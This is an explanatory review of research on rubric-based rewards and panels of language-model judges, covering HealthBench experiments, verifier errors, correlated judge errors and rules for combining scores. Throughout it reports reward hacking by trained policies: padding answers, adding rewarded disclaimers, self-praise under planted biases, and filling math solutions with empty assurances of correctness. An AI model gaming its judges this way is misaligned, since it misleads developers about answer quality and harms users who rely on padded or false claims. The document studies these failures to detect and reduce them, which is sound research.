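Test designers can write questions about animals because they already know that animals matter, but they may not know whom to include when an outcome has no precedent. A partial solution is to take old decisions whose harms took years to appear, give a model only the documents available at the time, and check whether it names the people who were eventually harmed. The model may have read about the harm during training, so the test would work best with decisions whose effects became known after its training data ends.

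## Training experiments with rubrics as the reward

An audit can count a rubric's gaps, but a gap does harm only if training leads a policy to exploit it. To test this, researchers train a policy on rubric scores and then evaluate its answers by another method. Most use group relative policy optimization. The policy writes several answers to each question, usually 16, and a judge scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average, and the process repeats for hundreds of steps.

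Gunjal and colleagues evaluated their policies on HealthBench, as many later researchers have. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for them. An answer earns points for good features and loses points for faults, and its score is the net total divided by the points available for good features. An answer that earns 8 of 10 points but loses 4 for a dangerous claim scores 0.4. Because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, a policy can score higher on it and still get worse in ways its criteria don't measure.

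### Rubrics against an overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several different rewards. In the simplest version, a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. In another, the judge read a rubric before giving its overall rating. Some versions also used a reference answer, which either the judge or the model that wrote the rubric could see. These are the scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions that the researchers had kept out of training:

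| Reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall rating after reading a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric helped in both cases. Some of the benefit comes from the information a good reference answer adds to it, but the list format seems to help too. Even rubrics written without reference answers, by a model as small as the policy, led to a score of 31.9 percent.

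Gunjal and colleagues also tested their models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions scored against fixed answers instead of rubrics. The rubric's relative advantage over a plain overall rating was 7 percent on this test, compared with as much as 31 percent on the rubric-based one.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with a wider range of rewards. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a model read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A larger model then scored two of the policy's answers on each item, aided by a small program when code could check the item exactly. The researchers trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

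The experiments used the same training method with an overall rating from the same judge, and with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it gives each answer a single score.

| Reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Overall rating | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
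| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist reward did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer meets specific requirements. The Skywork reward model did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge decides which answer is better overall. On all four benchmarks, the checklist reward beat an overall rating from the judge that scored the checklist.

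The reason may be that a judge can miss a failure when rating an answer as a whole but detect it when scoring checklist items. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge gave an overall rating of 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. When it scored the checklist items instead, the correct translation averaged 95.2 and the jumble got 0.

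In early experiments, the checklists also sometimes led policies to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues could respond to this only because they had noticed it. They added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, contain no excessive or off-topic material, and suit its context.

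Checklist scores were still weak on safety. In a benchmark of paired answers, they favored the better answer on 71.4 percent of safety items, compared with 93.0 percent for Skywork. This is probably because the checklists, like the generated rubrics in RubricBench, mostly checked whether an answer did what the user asked.

This training was also fairly mild. The policy learned from pairs of answers written by the original model, so it could not try new ways to get high scores from the judge and learn from the results.

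### Errors among the best answers

Under stronger optimization, a judge's mistakes about good answers matter much more than its mistakes about bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

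β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0.5, by 148.

Suppose a judge ranks the worse half of the original model's answers correctly but ranks the better half in reverse, so that a merely average answer gets the top score. The formula that Zhang and colleagues derive gives the chance that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the original model:

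| β | Accurate judge | Judge that reverses the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 50% |

The two judges are almost equally useful when there is little training. As training continues, the policy trained with the faulty judge improves, then loses everything it had gained, a decline called over-optimization.

A first-draft rubric is prone to this because good answers often tie. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each earned 18 of 20 points. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare such answers and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria included mentioning urgent imaging, which only one answer did. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

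The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with rubrics at different stages of refinement, and with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences. GPT-4.1 then compared each policy's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| First-draft rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
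| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Using a rubric therefore did not guarantee a better result. The first draft of the rubric did worse than the reward model in direct comparisons and about the same on HealthBench, while the most refined rubric did better on both. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rate would not reveal an omission in the rubrics that reflects GPT-4.1's own preferences. The HealthBench scores are a partial check because physicians wrote those criteria.

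In longer runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Refining the rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With ties counted as errors, even the rubrics refined with four varied pairs agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9 percent of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3 percent for the first draft.

### Points that stronger judges reject

A rubric score can rise because answers are improving or because the policy has learned what the verifier wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished these causes in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. In each field, they used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another.

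Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed the reference panel, which had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| Field and verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
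|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

A verifier's 83 percent agreement with the panel can hide errors that matter in training, because the figure includes many criteria on which the verifier's verdict never changes. Training raises the reward by changing the other verdicts, and a mistaken credit raises it as much as a deserved one. By the end of the weak medical run, most of the new credits were mistakes by the panel's standard. The true share may be higher, because the measure counts a credit as a mistake only if no panel member accepts it.

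HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run using the weak verifier with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rejected share again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

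The verifiers made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. For example, a criterion might require the city plan to state how much groundwater the city will sell and how it will replace the water. A verifier might give credit for a partial match, such as a plan that states only the amount (36.0 percent of mistakes), count a vague promise of sustainability as a replacement scheme (34.6 percent), or accept any discussion of water (29.4 percent). The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same mix, so a better verifier reduces these errors without eliminating any one kind. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might help with partial matches.

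Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak verifiers' scores kept rising almost to the end. However, the measure can only show whether a policy is learning the rubric, so it doesn't cover later generations if the rubric omits them.

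### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong verifier to study what happens when a judge applies an incomplete rubric fairly well. The three reference models compared the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical questions with this verifier. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

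In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench questions, which they had not used in training.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
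| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

In the HealthBench column, this policy's score rose by almost half during training, but judges who didn't see the criteria found its answers to the same questions slightly worse than before. So a HealthBench gain like the one Gunjal and colleagues report is weak evidence that answers have improved overall.

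A stronger verifier still reduced the loss considerably. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall loss in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. At least part of the remaining loss must have another source, and Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it in the rubrics.

Among 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions, presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, held 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of a fault such as a false claim, held 8.6 percent. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way to be wrong, vague or tedious. On HealthBench, the split was less extreme, at 76.1 to 22.5 percent.

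During training, the satisfaction rate for presence-based criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the rate for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which went from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The policy had learned to add the warnings that the rubric rewarded, but its separate safety rating, given by judges without the rubric, fell slightly over the same period.

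Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer, make more factual claims and contain more false ones. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it said more, though this may matter little to a patient who acts on a false claim.

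Answers got worse long before the policy had exhausted what the rubric rewards, far from the limit that the mathematical models describe. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the reference panel on the medical questions. The policy trained with the weak verifier never got above 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

### How far the result can be trusted

Instead of the rubric, the reference judges had instructions to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer that makes three times as many claims at the same error rate gets a lower rating. Conciseness is also one of the five qualities, but someone with a complicated illness might care more about completeness.

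Later experiments show how much such instructions can affect results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to evaluate several of their own policies, then evaluated some of them again with a prompt from another study. One policy was trained on a rubric plus extra criteria about precision, and its answers were almost three times as long as the original model's. It won 20.7 percent of comparisons with the original model under the first prompt and 88.6 percent under the second. The paper does not report results under the second prompt for a policy trained on a standard rubric, so it is unclear whether the original model would still beat that policy.

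Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts and found agreement similar to that between human graders. But the experts judged whether answers met individual criteria, not which answer was better overall. The three models may also make the same errors. The increase in false claims is harder to attribute to taste, although models also counted those claims.

The explanation based on presence-based criteria is also uncertain, because it rests on correlations and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rubric with a different balance of criteria. They ran each configuration once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The same pattern appeared in both fields and with both verifiers, so its direction is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

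A larger limitation is that the study compares the rubric-trained policy only with an untrained model. It shows that training on these rubrics can make answers worse, but a rubric fails as a defense only if training on an overall score would have done less harm.

### The missing comparison

Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the medical part of RubricHub with both kinds of reward. For the overall reward, a judge compared the policy's answer with one from the original model and chose the better one, considering the rubric's criteria, factual correctness and whether the content was necessary. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results.

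| | Original model | Rubric reward | Overall preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met, by weight | 22.6% | 35.7% | 27.5% |
| Share of sentences both necessary and correct | 46.6% | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,584 |
| Wins against the original model | – | 3.1% | 65.4% |

The rubric-trained policy met more of the rubric's criteria than the other policy did, but it did worse on necessity and correctness, which the criteria barely covered. On HealthBench questions, it won 7.1 percent of comparisons and the other policy won 71.6 percent. Judging by these win rates, the rubric increased the total loss in quality instead of only shifting it from one area to another.

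The size of the difference is probably misleading. During training, the overall reward was based on almost the same question that GPT-5.4 answered in the evaluation, and that question named two of the qualities the evaluation emphasized. The optimization pressure may also have been unequal. Both policies trained for the same number of passes through the data, but the rubric-trained one changed far more, at least in length. The damage also depends on the field, since in science a rubric-trained policy won 38.6 percent of comparisons with the original model.

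The overall reward still used the rubric. Its judge considered the criteria but could decide that another correct fact did not justify another page. The most successful version in Gunjal and colleagues' study also had the judge read the rubric and give a single rating, which worked better than adding up the points. Both results suggest that a rubric is more useful as a reminder to a judge than as a formula that replaces its judgment.

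Ryu and colleagues also tested whether absence-based criteria carry too little weight. They had a model raise those weights and trained a new policy, which won 8.5 percent of comparisons instead of 3.1 percent. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score was 37.2 percent with or without them. Both changes should have had larger effects if weight were the main problem. The existing criteria probably cover the wrong faults. "Does not fabricate eligibility criteria" doesn't penalize a policy for padding its answer or inventing a dosage, whatever the criterion's weight. Some researchers therefore add criteria as new faults appear during training, or vary the rubric at each step, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).

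### Planting a bias and watching a policy find it

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so researchers in these experiments had to infer what the policy was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. Their environment, CHERRL, gives each answer an ordinary rubric score and adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The policy learns from the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

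They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the rewarded feature may have been too rare in the model's early answers for training to reinforce it.

The timing of the exploitation's onset depended on how the feature related to good work. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the feature succeeded at the task more often than answers without it.

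| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers' quality. There were only six runs, but the order was consistent within each task. This suggests that a bias toward something loosely tied to quality, such as length or thoroughness, may be more dangerous than a bias toward something absurd. A short test run could also miss a bias that takes 400 steps to appear.

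An independent evaluation does not always reveal the damage. On an instruction-following test, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a model picks the better of two answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policy learned to satisfy.

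They then built an agent that uses training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent receives the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that might be spreading, and counts how often it appears at different steps. With its best underlying model, it detected the exploitation in all six runs and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation each missed three of the six, even though one had access to the scores. Self-praise in a single answer may look harmless, so the exploitation is easier to recognize from a steady increase across steps.

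All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The test also favors detection because each planted bias rewards a visible feature, which becomes more common as the policy exploits it. A consideration that the judge ignores earns no reward, and the sign of its neglect may be that something disappears from the output. An agent that compared early and late city plans could easily notice that the late ones were three times as long, but it would be less likely to notice that they no longer mentioned groundwater, because neither the rubric nor the score would give it a reason to check.

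## Measurements and experiments with panels of judges

A policy that earns reward by praising itself is exploiting a flaw in its judge. If the reward were the average of five judges' scores and only one of them liked self-praise, praising itself would earn the policy a fifth as much, and training might favor more useful behavior. A panel protects against a flaw only to the extent that its judges don't share it.

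If each judge answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority of five judges is right 84 percent of the time, and the majority of nine 90 percent. This illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a larger group is more likely to be right when voters do better than chance and err independently. But if all nine judges make the same mistakes, their majority is right 70 percent of the time, just like a single judge.

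Early tests of panels were encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Given a question and a reference answer, each judge decided whether a system's answer was correct. Across three sets of questions, the panel's agreement with people was 0.76 to 0.91 and GPT-4's was 0.63 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

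GPT-4 was a weak baseline, though. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its agreement on one dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. On another dataset, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel.

### Counting independent votes

How much a panel gains depends on how strongly its judges' errors correlate. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

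σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would be as informative as the panel:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, every judge counts in full. If r is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as

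9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would count as only about 2.56 votes. The first five already count as nearly 2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8 percent. On two similar sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

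Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, though some of these errors may be reasonable readings that the models share, because people often disagreed about the items too. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes. It counted as 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time. A simulated panel of ten people, with labels drawn from the hundred annotators' answers, counted as 5.79 votes on the original items.

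A much larger panel confirms that adding judges soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of item and found that the panel counted as 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people when measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human answers, such as a 60–30–10 split.

### When every judge agrees and is wrong

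An average correlation doesn't show how often the whole panel fails on the same item, as happens when every judge ignores the same consideration. Zhou and Lin (2026) measured this in *JuryProbe*. Three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, decided whether to accept short factual claims without looking anything up. The researchers had made some claims false by changing a number or a name. Among false claims that GPT-4o could recognize, all three judges accepted 15.9 percent of those with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. All three accepted only 3.1 percent of those with a wrong name, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

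Larger models did not solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims, the panel of small judges unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger models from the same three companies unanimously accepted 21.

Zhou and Lin call this false consensus. Developers often send an item to a person or a stronger model when judges disagree, but that safeguard cannot catch a unanimous mistake. If all five judges of a city plan overlook its groundwater sales, the plan will look less controversial than one that a single judge disputes.

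Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each company, the panel fell from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

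Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges that differ more deeply. They compared two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The comparison covered 5,003 judgments of individual rubric criteria that people had also made. They then took 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

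Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges into juries that returned the median verdict, but no jury reliably beat its most accurate judge. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. If so, some of the judges' shared errors came from missing information that no model could have supplied.

A panel's makeup can matter even when its judges disagree, because judges favor answers from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from models in the same four families, but no judge assessed its own answers. A Qwen judge may score a Qwen answer highly because the answer is good, so the study compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the support those answers got from the other three judges. In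 all four families, the family's own judge gave more support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5 percent of pairwise results relative to a panel balanced across families.

Familiarity may explain much of this favoritism. Judges could more easily predict the wording of answers from their own family, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61 percent. A developer who trains a Qwen policy with mostly Qwen judges may therefore reward it for continuing to sound like Qwen.

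The same judges chose whichever answer came first 78 percent of the time. Showing every pair in both orders cancels out this bias, but adding more judges who share it would not. When researchers know which error the judges share, changing the procedure can work better than enlarging the panel.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five judges score two city plans from 1 to 10. Four give Plan D a 9, and the fifth gives it a 2 after noticing that it would force people to move. All five give Plan E an 8.

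| Rule | Plan D (9, 9, 9, 9, 2) | Plan E (8, 8, 8, 8, 8) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9 | 8 | D |
| Mean | 7.6 | 8 | E |
| Minimum | 2 | 8 | E |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 4.8 | 8 | E |

When only one of five judges gives a low score, taking the median discards it. This helps if the score is a mistake but hurts if that judge is the only one who noticed a problem.

Averaging the scores gives one judge's warning some influence, but a larger panel can be worse at acting on it, because judges who miss the harm raise the average. If three more judges join and miss the harm too, Plan D's average rises to 8.1 and it wins.

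Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement of any kind, so a plan can score lower because one judge liked it more. A plan that gets four 5s and a 10 has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 4. If the last judge had also given it a 5, it would have scored 5.

Using the minimum score gives every judge a veto, so each additional judge raises the chance of a mistaken veto. If each judge mistakenly gives a good plan a very low score 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one such score is 23 percent with five independent judges and 37 percent with nine. Independence makes averaging more accurate, but it also makes mistaken vetoes more common when the minimum is used.

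Zhou and Lin compared accepting a claim when a majority of three judges approved it with accepting it only when all three did. Half the test claims were true and half contained wrong numbers. Requiring unanimity cut the share of false claims accepted from 42.7 to 20.1 percent, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 58.1 to 27.3 percent. About 58 percent of accepted claims were true under either rule, so giving each judge a veto made the panel stricter without making its approval more trustworthy. Unanimity worked better when the false claims contained wrong names, raising the true share of accepted claims from 84 to 92 percent.

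An objection can instead trigger a check. When the three judges disagreed about a claim, Zhou and Lin gave them a trusted reference and asked again. The panel still accepted 20.1 percent of the claims with wrong numbers, all of which the three judges had accepted unanimously, but it now accepted 76.2 percent of true claims. For Plan D, the city would investigate whether people have to move before deciding how much the 2 should count.

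False alarms also matter less when there are many alternatives. A system choosing among a million drafts can lose a random quarter of the good ones with little harm. A judge who objects to every plan that mentions relocation is harder to recover from, because that mistake removes a whole class of plans, including those that help people who want to move.

More complicated rules have not done much better. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of errors. Across four sets of items, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

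### Optimizing against a panel

The measurements so far concern answers that nobody had tailored to the panel. A policy or search that optimizes for the panel's scores can look for whatever the judges jointly overrate.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this with reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, before panels of prompted language models became common. They trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some groups, the seeds differed from the start of pretraining, the stage when a model learns from general text. In others, the models shared their pretraining and used different seeds only in the later stage, when they learned from human preferences.

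They used these groups to choose among several summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the outside evaluator. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one from the original model 85.3 percent of the time. Pooling five reward models raised this to 87.3 percent when they shared their pretraining and 90 percent when they did not.

Policies trained on the pooled scores, however, learned habits that every member rewarded. A policy trained to be helpful used a list format in about half its answers, although only 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data had one, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. Training for overall quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, which helped avoid mistakes but made them less informative. All five members of the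 group that scored accuracy judged only whether a summary agreed with its source, not how much it told the reader.

Eisenstein and colleagues think the members failed together because training moved the answers far from anything in the preference data. Reward models that disagree about borderline cases may still extrapolate in the same direction. A panel's disagreement before training therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist optimization.

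Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a more dramatic failure with language-model judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They asked a judge whether each solution was correct and based the reward on the probability of "Yes", without checking the solution against the true answer. At first the policy acted as its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost as quickly as it did when the reward used true answers.

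With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or to repeat the answer over and over, and the judge tended to accept these solutions.

The researchers then used four judges: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The policy found forms of reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the solution was wrong.

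This happened even though the combining rule gave a dissenting judge unusual influence. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which amounts to a geometric mean. If three judges give a solution 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.29. A solution that gets 0.5 from all four would score higher. One judge that firmly rejected the empty assurances could therefore have stopped them from raising a solution's score, so the failure suggests none did so consistently.

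Giving the judge some true answers worked much better. When the judge saw the true answer to 10 percent of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. Empty assurances presumably no longer raised the policy's reward on those problems, and the policy could not tell which problems they were. This remedy is easy to apply in mathematics, where someone can supply the correct number, but no one can tell a city for certain what its plan will do to people in 2060.

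### Which errors survive averaging

These failures have a simple mathematical explanation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error about a response into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. If the parts are independent, the variance of the average error is

shared variance + (individual variance / k)

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that is individual to each judge. A judge may also be harsh or generous on a particular task, but this doesn't affect which response wins because it raises or lowers every score on that task equally.

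Afrin and Shihab then calculate how far a search can exploit what remains. If errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the average amount by which a panel overrates the winner of K drafts is at most

√(2v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Suppose each judge of a city plan has a typical error, or standard deviation, of 10 points out of 100.

| Panel | Typical error of the average | Limit with 10 drafts | Limit with a million drafts |
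|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.0 | 21.5 | 52.6 |
| Five judges, r = 0 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 23.5 |
| Five judges, r = 0.5 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 40.7 |
| Endless judges, r = 0.5 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 37.2 |

When half of the variance is shared, increasing the panel from five judges to infinitely many lowers the limit by less than a tenth. Searching a million drafts instead of ten multiplies it by almost two and a half. The guarantee may also fail during training, because a policy that learns from the judges' past scores can move toward responses on which their errors are larger.

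Comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal the error they share. Suppose all five give a plan 80. The plan may deserve 80, or it may sell the city's groundwater and deserve 50, in which case every judge overrates it by 30 points. The scores and the level of disagreement are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions or an outside measure of quality.

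The outside measure can have errors too, like the reference panel in the medical training experiments. If researchers compare the panel with one stronger judge, any random error by that judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. Such pairs are hard to find for open-ended work. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

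*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. Its Theorem 3 covers a policy trained on the average of n reward models drawn from the same training process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the result in the limit matches training on people's true preferences. If the models share a bias, a larger panel only brings the policy closer to the one that the bias favors.

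### When pooling helps

A panel still does better than one arbitrarily chosen judge. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. A small model that rarely solved the problems wrote all the answers. The panel of five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and it overrated its choices less.

The combining rule made little difference in that test. Using the mean gave correct answers to 12 problems, using the minimum gave 13, and using the single judge that had looked best beforehand gave 9. Neither difference from the mean was statistically significant. Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences between rules. In their results, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was somewhat worse overall. Neither study tested a case like Plan D, in which one judge weighs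 something that the others ignore, so neither shows that the mean is the best rule there.

Panels look worse when compared with the best single judge, as in the work by Kohli and by Rao and Callison-Burch. But finding the best judge requires items with known answers, and a different judge may be best on the next task. A panel can therefore be a sensible precaution for a developer who cannot test the candidate judges, even if it adds almost nothing for one who can.

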